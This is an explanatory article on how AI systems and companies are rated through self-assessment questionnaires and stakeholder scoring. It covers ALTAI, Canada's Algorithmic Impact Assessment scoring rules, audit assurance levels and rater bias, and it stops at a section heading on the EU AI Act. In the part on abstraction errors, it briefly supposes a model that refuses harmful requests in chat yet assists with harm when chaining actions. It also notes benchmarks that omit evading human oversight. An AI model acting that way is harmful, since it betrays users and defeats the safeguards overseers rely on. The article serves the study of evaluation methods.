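# Self-Assessment Questionnaires and Multi-Stakeholder Scoring of AI Systems

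## What self-assessments and stakeholder ratings of AI are

In a self-assessment, the organisation that builds or runs an AI system evaluates it by answering questions about it. Staff usually fill in a questionnaire on safety, privacy, fairness and similar matters, and their answers yield a score, a chart or a list of things to improve. In a stakeholder rating, groups with different roles, such as developers, users or experts in the field where the system is used, each score the system. Organisations use these scores to find weaknesses in their own systems and to choose between suppliers, and researchers use them to compare AI companies. A rater is any person, team or program that assigns a score.

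*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) compares ratings of an off-the-shelf AI component that a Norwegian online marketplace for used goods had bought to recommend products to shoppers. Two of the company's senior employees filled in a European checklist on trustworthy AI, and three outside researchers filled it in separately. The company rated the component's transparency near the top of the scale, while one researcher gave it zero. To interpret such a gap, a reader needs to know where each rater's evidence came from, what exactly each rater was scoring, and what the score was supposed to measure.

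### Who supplies the evidence and who scores it

In the simplest arrangement, the organisation does both. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (2025) describes a typical case in which a team with business and technical backgrounds answered a web questionnaire about its own industrial AI system. The team received a chart of the scores, which were highest for privacy and lower for human oversight and effects on society. Nobody outside the project took part. Insiders know things that outsiders cannot see, but they also have an interest in the result.

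An organisation can also report on itself and leave the scoring to others. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scoring of AI developers' openness, has worked partly from reports that the developers submitted. The value of such a score depends on how thoroughly the scorers verify the answers, which means checking them against evidence that the respondent does not control. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI companies, and the levels differ largely in how much the auditors verify. At the lowest level, auditors test the system for a few weeks or months, but for the company's organisation and training processes they rely on written statements, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage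 and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

Outsiders can gather the evidence as well as score it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators using public material. Two researchers independently gave each of the 480 company-indicator pairs an initial score and backed it with a source and a quotation, so anyone can retrace the scoring. The weakness of this method is that what a company publishes may understate or overstate what it does. The AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade leading AI companies, uses both public material and companies' answers to a survey, so it relies partly on self-reporting.

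Finally, several stakeholder groups can score the same thing, each drawing on what it knows from its own work. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) used a panel of technologists, architects, developers, subject experts and business staff to compare suppliers of AI platforms. Each panel member gave each supplier a mark from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, in several usage scenarios. The researchers averaged the marks within each dimension and added up the nine averages, for a total between 9 and 90. They did not keep the individual marks, so nobody can check whether the developers and the business staff agreed, although that comparison is a main reason for asking different groups.

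Evaluations often mix these arrangements. In the Norwegian case, the company assessed itself, while the researchers used information the company gave them and their own inspection of the service.

### The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI

The checklist in that case was the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), a voluntary questionnaire from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The European Commission set up the group in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, industry and civil society. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements and a first list of questions about them. The Commission piloted the list from June to December of that year. The pilot included fifty in-depth interviews with companies and two public questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical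 respondents (High-Level Expert Group on AI, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, 2020). More than 350 stakeholders took part (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, 2023).

The group then shortened the list, cut ambiguous adjectives, and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It published the final version on 17 July 2020. A team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork, Ireland, built an online version. The expert group has since disbanded, but the questionnaire remains in use.

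Its questions fall under the seven requirements:

| Requirement | Main topics | One of the questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Effects on human decisions; supervision by people | Is there a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, general safety, accuracy, reliability | Did you test the system by attacking it yourselves? |
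| Privacy and data governance | Personal data; quality and handling of data | Can people flag privacy problems? |
| Transparency | Traceability, explanation, communication with users | Can you trace which data led to a given decision? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias, accessibility, participation | Did you consult affected communities on what counts as fair? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Environment, work and skills, democracy | Could the system de-skill the workforce? |
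| Accountability | Auditability, risk management | Can independent third parties audit the system? |

No single employee is likely to know all of this, so the group recommends a multidisciplinary team from inside or outside the organisation. Its examples of members are designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-end staff who will work with the system, legal or compliance officers, and management. The examples do not include people affected by the system's decisions, but several of the questions are about whether the organisation consulted them. Practice can fall short of the recommendation. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) describes three European pilots of health technology for older people in which one coordinator per pilot completed the questionnaire on behalf of the team.

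Before starting the ALTAI self-assessment, an organisation should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a separate review of whether the system could infringe rights such as non-discrimination or the protection of personal data. Radclyffe and colleagues point out that a missing or very poor rights assessment does not lower the ALTAI result, though one would expect it to.

The online questionnaire uses colour to show what each question is for. Questions on a white background establish what kind of system it is, and answers to blue questions feed into a list of recommendations. Red text marks where respondents judge their own compliance. Rajamäki and colleagues explain that respondents rate themselves at the end of each section on a five-step scale from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"). The tool then draws a radar chart with seven axes, one for each requirement. The further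 out the line lies on an axis, the better the organisation has rated itself on that requirement.

In ALTAI's disclaimer, the members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI do not guarantee that a system assessed with the list complies with the seven requirements, and they accept no liability for damage that results from relying on the list. *How to complete ALTAI*, the group's instructions for the web tool, describes the results as a help in finding areas for improvement and as confidential to the organisation. The group did not offer the chart as proof of trustworthiness for suppliers to show to customers.

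Some later users have tried to back up the answers. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) pairs ALTAI's requirements with evidence a health-care organisation could produce. For human oversight, this includes screen controls that let a clinician overrule the system, rules for escalating doubtful cases, and training materials. An outsider can then ask to see the training materials instead of relying on a "yes" to the question about training.

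### Scoring a model, a system or a company

The same questionnaire can give different results depending on whether raters apply it to a model, a deployed system or a company. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A deployed system wraps one or more models in an interface, filters, data sources and connections to other software. A company typically runs many systems, some only for internal use, and has policies, staff and computers that no test of a single product covers. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for documenting evaluations, makes the choice between model and whole system part of the first question an evaluator must settle.

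The difficulty appeared early, when Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to SMIRK in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. SMIRK is a research prototype that brakes a car automatically when a pedestrian is in the way, and they treated it as a parts supplier's product. Some questions about user interaction did not apply, because drivers deal with the whole car and hardly at all with any one of its dozens of subsystems. The car manufacturer would decide, for example, whether a dashboard light should tell the driver that the braking system is ready. The supplier also could not answer the larger questions about society and the environment alone. A score for the component would therefore leave gaps that only the car manufacturer could fill.

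Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part as if it stood for the whole, and they describe four common forms. An auditor may examine the flagship product and miss a riskier internal tool. The product may change after the test, for instance when the company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, so the finding no longer describes what people use. Components that are each safe on their own may be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still assist with harm once it can chain many actions together. Finally, a company may guard its public service well but leave the model itself exposed to theft, and a thief can run it without any of the safeguards. In each case the original finding can be accurate, but it is a mistake to read it as a verdict on the company.

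Even careful studies have to rate companies partly by their models. For some indicators, the White House study scored each company on its flagship model or system as of 31 December 2024. This was reasonable because the September 2023 version of the commitments concerned each company's most advanced model, but a reader who sees only the company's total could easily assume it covers the company's other models. It is just as easy to assume that a company with excellent written policies makes good products, when it can still release a poor one.

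### Construct, rubric, reliability, validity and bias

The quality that raters want to measure is called the construct. Raters cannot measure constructs such as transparency, safety and trustworthiness directly, so they need a rubric, a set of written rules for what earns each score. One indicator in the White House study was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. Under its rubric, raters considered whether the company explicitly identifies such a team and whether its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

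A single rating label may cover several constructs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) divides "success" for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, into whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed its rules, and whether it was right to commit to the action it took. A scoring method can measure one of these well and another badly. Two raters who both write "success: 4" may mean different things.

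Reliability is how closely scores would match if the rating were repeated or done by other raters. Suppose an employee rates a system's transparency at 3 in March and at 1 in April, although neither the system nor its documentation has changed. The rating is unreliable, so neither score should carry much weight. Agreement between raters is the most important kind of reliability for stakeholder scores. Ma and colleagues also list stability over time, consistency between versions of an evaluation, and consistency among questions about the same concept.

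Validity is how far a score measures its construct. If a company has a large and powerful trust and safety team but has never written publicly about it, raters who rely on public documents will consistently mark it down under the rubric above. Their scores are reliable and may be valid as a measure of what the company discloses, but they are not valid as a measure of the team's power. Specialists in testing therefore attach validity to a particular interpretation and use of a score rather than to the test itself, a view that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces to the psychologist Samuel Messick. For example, an ALTAI chart can be a sound basis for a discussion inside a company but a poor basis for a purchase.

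A score can also lose validity when the questions leave out part of the construct. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 questions from AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, with the model capabilities relevant under the EU's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned the tendency to make up facts. None of it concerned evading human oversight or self-replication, so a high total on those tests would not measure either capability.

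Bias is error that runs in one direction and so does not average out. If product teams tend to rate their own systems one point too high, asking ten teams instead of one leaves the extra point in place. A simple formula makes this plain. Write a rater's score as

score = true value + *b* + *e*,

where *b* is a bias that all the raters share and *e* is random error that differs from rater to rater. If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 4 raters has a random error of about 0.5 points, and the average of 100 raters about 0.1. The shared bias *b* is the same size in both averages. More raters make the result steadier without moving it any closer to the truth than *b* allows.

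Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong. For example, three raters might score the safety of four systems from 1 to 5 after reading the suppliers' safety reports, and all give the systems 5, 4, 2 and 1. Later tests might show that the correct scores were 1, 2, 4 and 5. The raters would have ranked the systems in reverse order because the suppliers with the worst problems had written the longest and most reassuring reports.

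Raters can agree on an AI test result that is misleading. Caban describes a flawed benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Raters who applied the pass rule correctly would have agreed on every one of those passes. Caban makes the same point about agents tested on simulated customers. If the simulation misrepresents how real people speak, the results are distorted even when raters agree on them. The same risk arises when outsiders score a company on its own report. If five graders all rely on the same overly favorable account, their agreement will not reveal the problem.

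## How a questionnaire turns answers into a score

A questionnaire's designers make many of the decisions that shape the score before anyone fills it in. They choose principles such as privacy or fairness, write questions about each one, and assign points to each possible answer. They also decide how to add up the points and where to set the boundaries between risk levels. Two competent teams could therefore start from the same principles and rate the same system differently.

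### From principle to level

In *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*, Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024) took 17 principles from a review of 200 documents on AI ethics and wrote multiple-choice questionnaires for use in Brazil. The questionnaires cover data protection, children, discrimination and consumer rights. The team chose these themes because Brazil had extensive legislation on them, although it had no general AI law. A harm that Brazilian law had not yet addressed was therefore less likely to get its own questionnaire.

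Each question in Corrêa and colleagues' questionnaire concerns at least three principles, and each answer raises the impact score for those principles, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. One bad answer can therefore worsen three scores, so the scores for different principles are not independent. Corrêa and colleagues want an outside party to run the assessment and a human ethics board to make the final judgement.

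The answer options limit what a respondent can report. A team that is halfway through testing for bias can report that on a five-step scale but not with a yes or a no. Each answer is worth a number of points, which sets how much it counts toward the score. The points within a topic, or dimension, add up to a dimension score. Some questionnaires stop there, as ALTAI does with its seven self-ratings, while others add the dimension scores together and assign a level based on the total.

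Designers make these choices separately, so scores from different questionnaires are not comparable. In *trustSense*, Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues (2025) present a questionnaire on how well an organisation's staff are prepared to oversee AI. They could not compare its results numerically with those of ALTAI and similar tools because the tools use different measures and scales.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

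Canada's federal government publishes both its questionnaire and its scoring rule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before using an automated decision system. The directive covers systems that make an administrative decision about a client, or an assessment related to one. The department answers the questions itself, and the result determines which safeguards it must adopt.

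The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk. Their points add up to the raw impact score:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |

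The impact questions cover effects on people's rights, health and finances and on the environment, and whether those effects are reversible. They carry slightly fewer points than the questions about data. The Secretariat weights each question by the risk involved, but a threat to someone's health and the use of several data sources have no natural unit in common, so the weights are a matter of judgement.

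Another 41 questions produce the mitigation score, which measures how well the department manages the risks. Consultations can earn up to 10 points, and measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy up to 67, for a maximum of 77. If *R* is the raw impact score and *M* the mitigation score, the rule is:

- if *M* is below 80% of 77, which is 61.6 points, the current score is *R*;
- if *M* is 61.6 or more, the current score is *R* minus 15%, or 0.85 × *R*.

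The current score, expressed as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. The table below shows the current percentage range for each level alongside the main requirements from the directive's April 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Who may decide | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None | None |
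| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | Documentation | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

A department can replace the expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers and telling clients how to challenge a decision.

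A single point can change the requirements a system must meet. Suppose a department plans a system to decide applications for hardship payments, and the department's answers give a raw score of 88. That is 52.1% of 169, which puts the system at Level III. The mitigation score is 61, or 79.2% of the maximum, one point short of the deduction, so the system stays at Level III. At that level, a human must make every final decision, and the deputy head must approve the system.

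The department then starts logging each time staff overrule the system, which earns one more mitigation point and brings the mitigation score to 62, or 80.5%. The current score falls to 0.85 × 88 = 74.8, which is 44.3% of 169 and puts the system at Level II. The system may now decide applications without a human, and the deputy head no longer has to approve it.

A system receives the full deduction at 62 mitigation points and none below that, and further points do not increase it. The deduction lowers the level only of systems whose raw scores are fairly close to a boundary. A Level III system drops to Level II only if its raw score is no more than about 59%, because 0.85 × 59 is about 50. A system with a raw score of 65% falls to 55% and stays at Level III however good its safeguards are. No system can drop two levels. The Secretariat does not explain why it chose 80% and 15%, or how it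 rounds a score such as 85 points, which comes to 50.3% and lies between two ranges.

### How the design of the questions distorts the score

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* scores a machine-learning model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits. About 300,000 of these cases arise each year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the department can close the cases where the model predicts no change. On an earlier version of the questionnaire, the system scored 30 of a maximum 126 raw points, or 23.8%, which is Level I. Three more points would have raised it to 26.2% and Level II, where expert review is compulsory, and several single answers on the form carried four points each.

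One fault is that the form asks yes/no questions about matters of degree. The department answered "no" when asked whether the stakes of the decisions were very high, and so received no points. Elsewhere on the form, it reported that the model identifies unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time, and described the worst case, in which the model wrongly predicts no change for someone entitled to a higher benefit. The stakes for that person may be well above trivial without being "very high", but trivial and moderate stakes both score zero.

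*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) criticised the Canadian questionnaire for subjective yes/no questions that left no room to elaborate. It also objected that the mitigation questions establish only whether the department has documented processes for handling problems. A weak process can therefore earn the same points as a good one.

Free-text boxes do not solve this if the text does not affect the points. When the benefits department had to explain its answers on how long the effects would last, on rights, and on equality and privacy, it gave the same paragraph all three times, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. In the risk section, the department also stated that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four points. In the mitigation section, it stated that the information stayed within a closed system with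 no connections to any other system, which earned a point for safety. The tool counted both answers, although an automatic check could have flagged the contradiction.

The questionnaire also handles missing knowledge badly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells respondents who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no credit, but not for risk questions, where the lowest score means the lowest risk. If the invented department did not know the answers to two risk questions worth four points each, its raw score would be 80 (47.3%) instead of 88, and the missing answers alone would put the system at Level II. Giving unknown answers the highest risk score would encourage the department to find out.

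Questions that do not apply cause a similar problem. The benefits department reported that it had not analyzed its data using Gender-based Analysis Plus, a Canadian method for checking how a policy affects different groups. The next question was whether the analysis was publicly available. The form records "no" and zero points, so the department lost the points for both questions because of one missing analysis.

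Respondents who did not build the system are the most likely to lack answers. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that outside vendors had developed 38% of the AI systems in the federal government's public register. A department that buys a system may not know who collected the training data or how the algorithm changes over time. Under the rule for unknown answers, a supplier that withholds this information can make a system look less risky. One remedy is to give each role its own questions. Kioskli and colleagues wrote separate questionnaires for the technical teams that develop AI and for the professionals who use its results, such as doctors.

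Adding up points also lets strong answers offset weak ones. In the current Canadian scoring, a system that received all 52 points for impact and all 8 for the type of decision, but none in the other areas, would score 60 of 169, or 36%. That would make it Level II, "moderate impact", despite the worst possible answers about its effects on people. A real system would get some points elsewhere, but it would need another 27 to reach Level III. Mitigation scoring has the same problem, because a department could earn none of the 10 consultation points and still qualify for the deduction with the other 67. A minimum score for each area, or a rule that certain answers lead directly to a higher level, would prevent this.

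Finally, respondents can see the score while they answer. The online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* displays the current score, the raw and mitigation scores and the impact level, and departments may use it as many times as they need. This helps with planning, because a team can learn early which safeguards would matter. But a team just above a boundary between impact levels can also easily reconsider its borderline answers, such as whether the stakes are "very high".

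### A classroom test of impact assessments

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, observed 38 university students with some knowledge of machine learning using the Canadian questionnaire and two others, from Microsoft and the United States government's Chief Information Officers Council. The exercise took place in one 80-minute online class in March 2023. The students worked in teams of three or four, with each member playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Each team assessed an imaginary video chatbot, either for general use or for first-round job interviews. The students answered a short survey before and after the exercise.

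Of the three questionnaires, only the Canadian one calculated a score, and many students did not understand the calculation or found the numbers hard to interpret. One suggested that teams should be able to go back and see "what alternative choices would result in a lower score". That would make the scoring easier to understand, but also easier to aim for a particular level. The scoring can confuse experts too. Johnson and Heidari's paper gives the maximum scores as 51 and 34 points, but those were the numbers of questions. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximums as 126 and 46.

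The students also noticed several of the faults described above. Those who used the Canadian questionnaire to assess the general-use chatbot were especially likely to find that parts of the questionnaire did not fit. One wrote that it seemed meant for someone who both creates a model and applies it in a particular field. The same student pointed out that a department could satisfy many mitigation questions with an in-house procedure, whatever it contained.

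The exercise seemed to influence how the students thought. Half of them changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product, and their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. But these changes are weak evidence that the questionnaires had an effect, because every student completed one, leaving no comparison group that only discussed the product for an hour, and Johnson and Heidari did not test for statistical significance. The students' confusion is also a rough guide to how officials would cope, since the students knew little about the imaginary product and had no colleagues in legal or privacy departments to consult.

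The Canadian questionnaire has since grown from 51 to 65 risk questions and from 34 to 41 mitigation questions. The section on the system used to have one question worth no points, and now has nine worth up to 17. Among other things, they cover who developed and configured the system, which partly addresses the complaint about builders and buyers. The maximum for consultations has risen from 2 points to 10. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest major update to June 2025 and reports that the update also gave respondents more space to explain impacts and safeguards.

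The 80% threshold, the 15% deduction, the four ranges and the instruction about unknown answers have not changed, but raw scores from the two versions are not comparable. The benefits model's 30 points would be only 18% of the current maximum, though the department would also have to answer more questions that can add points.

### What Canada's AI register leaves out

In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of the AI systems that its departments use or are developing. Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 federal organisations. Most entries emphasise technical abilities and efficiency. About a quarter do not specify what data the system uses, and the entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret its results. Some describe a system as a pilot or an experiment, but many do not mention errors or limitations, even for tasks such as classification,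 where mistakes are expected.

The entry for a border agency search tool is a serious example. The tool flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry has almost no information on how officers review the flags, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically leads to a search.

Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments among the entries, and they cite an earlier study in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. Departments did not necessarily break the rules in the other 96% of cases, because the directive covers only systems in use that affect decisions about clients. In the register, 44% of systems are still in development. About 86% are for government employees, and many of these do routine work such as translating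 or summarising documents. A tool for employees may still be covered, though, because it can affect a client's benefits, as the recalculation model does.

The register may also have gaps because the Government of Canada compiled it from existing material, including impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. The government describes this first version as a basic one for gathering feedback. A department may therefore train its staff well without this appearing in the register. Interpreting the entries also involved some judgement. One researcher did the initial coding and discussed it with three colleagues, and the team did not calculate how closely coders agreed.

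Missing systems are harder to assess than missing details. The immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to process visa, study permit and work permit applications, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. The register has no entry under that name, and Das and colleagues could not determine whether the government had left the tool out or listed it under another name.

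## Reasons to trust or doubt an organisation's own answers

Canadian government departments describe and score their own systems. The argument for letting organisations do this is that insiders know more about a system than outsiders do, answering questions prompts them to notice and fix problems, questionnaires are cheap enough to cover many systems, and regulators and customers can hold an organisation to its signed answers.

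The premises about knowledge and accountability are reasons to believe the answers, while those about repair and cost are reasons to use a questionnaire even if no outsider believes them. Using a questionnaire to inform outsiders can conflict with using it to help the team itself, because a team that writes candidly about its weaknesses for its own benefit may stop once a buyer or regulator reads the form.

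### Knowledge, cost and accountability

Staff can see failed tests, complaints and internal disagreements that never become public, so they often do know more than outsiders. But a system's buyer and maker may each know only part of what there is to know, as with the supplier of the pedestrian-braking component and the Canadian departments that rely on outside vendors. There may also be facts that neither knows. For example, a job applicant whom a system wrongly rejects may never learn why and never complain. Insiders are therefore most reliable on what their own organisation did, and least reliable on parts it bought and people it never hears from.

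Questionnaires let a regulator cover more systems than outside audits, which are slow. Suppose a regulator has 500 working days for 200 systems, an audit takes 50 days and reading a questionnaire takes one. The regulator can audit ten systems and learn nothing about the other 190, or it can read all 200 questionnaires and audit the six systems that look worst. Using questionnaires this way works only if the answers help to identify the bad systems. If the organisations with the worst systems give the most favourable answers, the regulator will audit the more honest organisations and would do better to choose systems at random.

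Accountability depends on someone being able to detect a false answer. Let *g* be what an organisation gains from a false answer, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. An organisation that considers only money will profit from lying whenever

*g* > *p* × *F*.

If a regulator checks one answer in 50 and recognises half of the false ones it checks, a false answer has a 1% chance of being detected, so the penalty must be at least 100 times the gain to deter it. Conscience and concern for reputation restrain many organisations even without such a penalty, but a scheme that relies on them depends on those motives rather than on the organisation's signature.

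The answer must also be specific enough that someone could show it to be false. An inspector can check "We compared error rates for men and women before each release this year" against dated records, whereas "We take fairness seriously" does not commit a company to anything specific. A confidential result, such as ALTAI's, may still help the team, but it does not make the organisation accountable to outsiders.

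### What happened when a large research project used ALTAI

The Human Brain Project, a European neuroscience programme with more than 100 partner organisations that ran from 2013 to 2023, offers evidence on whether answering a questionnaire makes people reflect. In January 2021 an ethics review required the project to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. The project's ethics team turned the ALTAI questions into an online survey and sent it to every part of the project that autumn. The team received 129 responses and analysed 115.

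Only 14 respondents reached the ethical questions. The survey ended for the 75 who answered that they did not work with AI. Of the 40 who did, 26 answered that their system was not "significant", meaning that its design did not involve interacting with people in a way that might affect them or society. Nearly two-thirds of the people who worked with AI therefore left the assessment on their own judgement. Some researchers were also unsure whether the definition of AI covered their work.

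The remaining 14 showed some awareness of risk. Eight accepted that their system could do damage if it failed or someone misused it, and eight that poor accuracy could have bad consequences. Some described precautions, such as testing each change to the code or comparing a model's results with known good ones. One planned a shut-down mechanism for a robot arm.

Other answers acknowledged a problem and then dismissed it. One respondent said the datasets were biased towards certain regions but denied that this raised any issue of discrimination. Several passed responsibility to the clinicians or other users who would apply the system, or considered the work too far from a finished product to worry about. One respondent, asked how ethics had entered the system's development, replied "not at all" and explained that the team was training a neural network and had no ethical concerns.

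The survey helped the ethics team see where colleagues had not thought a problem through, and the team planned to follow up with them. It is much weaker evidence that the respondents learned anything, because nobody measured their views before and after, and there is no record of a question leading anyone to change a system. ALTAI also gives little help with fixing problems. A researcher who has added explanations to a system cannot tell from the list whether those explanations are good enough for their audience.

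However, the conditions were poor for reflection. People answered alone, although ALTAI recommends a mixed team, and many were doing basic research whose uses nobody could predict. They were also contributing to a report that the project had to submit to the European Commission, which may have made them less candid. A product team that discusses the questions shortly before a launch might learn more from them.

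### How answers go wrong

An organisation can give a wrong or misleading answer without lying. For example, a questionnaire might ask a company that sells software for ranking job applicants whether it tests the software for bias. The company could mislead the reader in five ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Problem | What the company does | Penalties | Better wording | Required evidence |
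|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate overstatement | Answers yes without having run a test | Help if detection is likely | Helps little | Helps a lot, since there is no test report to show |
| Selective disclosure | Reports a good result for sex and omits a bad one for age | Help only if the rules also punish omissions | Helps if the question covers every test, including failures | Helps only if the checker sees the full test log |
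| Sincere overconfidence | Runs one small test and believes the problem is solved | Help little | Helps if the question requires sample sizes and error rates | Helps a lot |
| Generous reading | Counts a quick look at some rankings as a test | Help little, since the answer is arguably true | Helps a lot if the question defines a test | Helps |
| Policy in place of results | Answers yes because a written policy requires tests, though staff ignore it | Help little if the question does not separate policy from practice | Helps if the question is about the latest test and what changed afterwards | Helps if it comes from daily work; the policy itself proves nothing |

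Penalties work mainly on people who know that they are misleading the reader. They can also backfire, because a cautious lawyer will replace a precise statement with a vague one if only the precise one carries legal risk. Better wording takes little effort and would prevent much of the generous interpretation. Respondents must decide for themselves what counts as "significant" in the Human Brain Project's wording and as "very high" stakes on the Canadian form, and in both cases the lower answer means less work.

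Requiring evidence addresses the most problems, but it is weaker when the respondent chooses what to submit. A company can submit its three best test reports, all genuine, and leave out a fourth with worse results. To prevent this, a checker needs a list that the company made before it knew the results, such as a log of planned tests. Evidence also takes time to produce and read, which reduces the main advantage of a questionnaire, so it makes sense to require it only for the few answers that most affect the overall assessment.

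*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "ethicswashing" for a misleading, superficial commitment to ethics with no meaningful action behind it. The term fits a company that publishes a testing policy for show, but not one whose staff sincerely think the policy works, although the two may hand in identical forms. An outsider who finds a gap between a company's score and the facts usually cannot tell which of the five causes produced it. Dishonesty is therefore only one possible explanation for the Norwegian marketplace's high transparency rating.

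### How people rate their own work

Psychologists have long compared employees' ratings of their own job performance with ratings by the people around them. *Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings* (Conway and Huffcutt, 1997) pooled the results of many such studies and calculated average correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

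| Who rated the employee | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Supervisor and peer | 0.34 |
| Employee and supervisor | 0.22 |
| Employee and peer | 0.19 |
| Employee and subordinate | 0.14 |

A correlation of 0.22 is low. It means the two sets of ratings share about 5% of their variation (0.22 squared). *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), a later meta-analysis of 115 samples and 37,752 people, reported the same correlation between employees' self-ratings and their supervisors' ratings, or 0.34 after correction.

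The later analysis also measured how much people inflate their ratings. In Western samples, employees rated themselves 0.32 standard deviations higher than their supervisors did. If supervisors' ratings follow a bell curve, the average self-rating is higher than about 63% of them. That exaggeration is modest, and if it were the same for everyone, a manager could subtract it from each self-rating without changing the ranking. The low correlation is more serious because subtraction can't correct it. It means that the employees who rate themselves highest are often not the ones their supervisors rate highest.

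Supervisors make mistakes too. Conway and Huffcutt found an average reliability of 0.50 for supervisors' ratings, a measure of how well different supervisors agree about the same employee. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, which covers 132 samples, reports 0.65 overall, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff. Some of the gap between employees' and supervisors' ratings therefore comes from the supervisors, but supervisors still agree with each other far more than they agree with the employee. Conway and Huffcutt add that the groups seem to have somewhat different perspectives on performance, so an employee who disagrees with a supervisor may have seen something the supervisor missed.

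Agreement is higher when ratings require less interpretation. In the 2009 analysis, one of the main influences on agreement was whether a study used performance indicators that require no judgement. *Factors Affecting the Convergence of Self-Peer Ratings on Contextual and Task Performance* (2000) compared 408 workers' self-ratings with their coworkers' ratings and found the closest match on quantity of work. For an AI questionnaire, this favours asking "How many complaints did you receive last year, and how many led to a change?" over "How responsive are you to complaints?"

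In the same study, workers who rated themselves lower on contextual performance, such as helping colleagues, than their coworkers rated them tended to score higher on social desirability, the wish to present oneself favourably. This complicates the idea that people inflate their ratings to look good. These workers may have been modest in their self-ratings, or skilled at impressing the people around them.

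These figures do not apply directly to organisations. An employee rates a year of personal work largely from memory, while an organisation can look up records, consult several departments and have a lawyer review the draft. The person who fills in the form may not have built the system, and a compliance officer may be willing to mark down the engineers. These differences should bring self-ratings closer to outside ratings. But a company may have a sale or a lighter regulatory burden at stake, and an outside assessor rarely knows a company as well as a supervisor knows an employee, which should push the ratings further apart.

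It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 0.32 standard deviations from a company's ALTAI chart. The caution about rankings and the preference for questions about countable things still apply, because in both situations the rater has a stake in the result and vague scales allow that stake to affect the score.

### The EU AI Act's internal-control route

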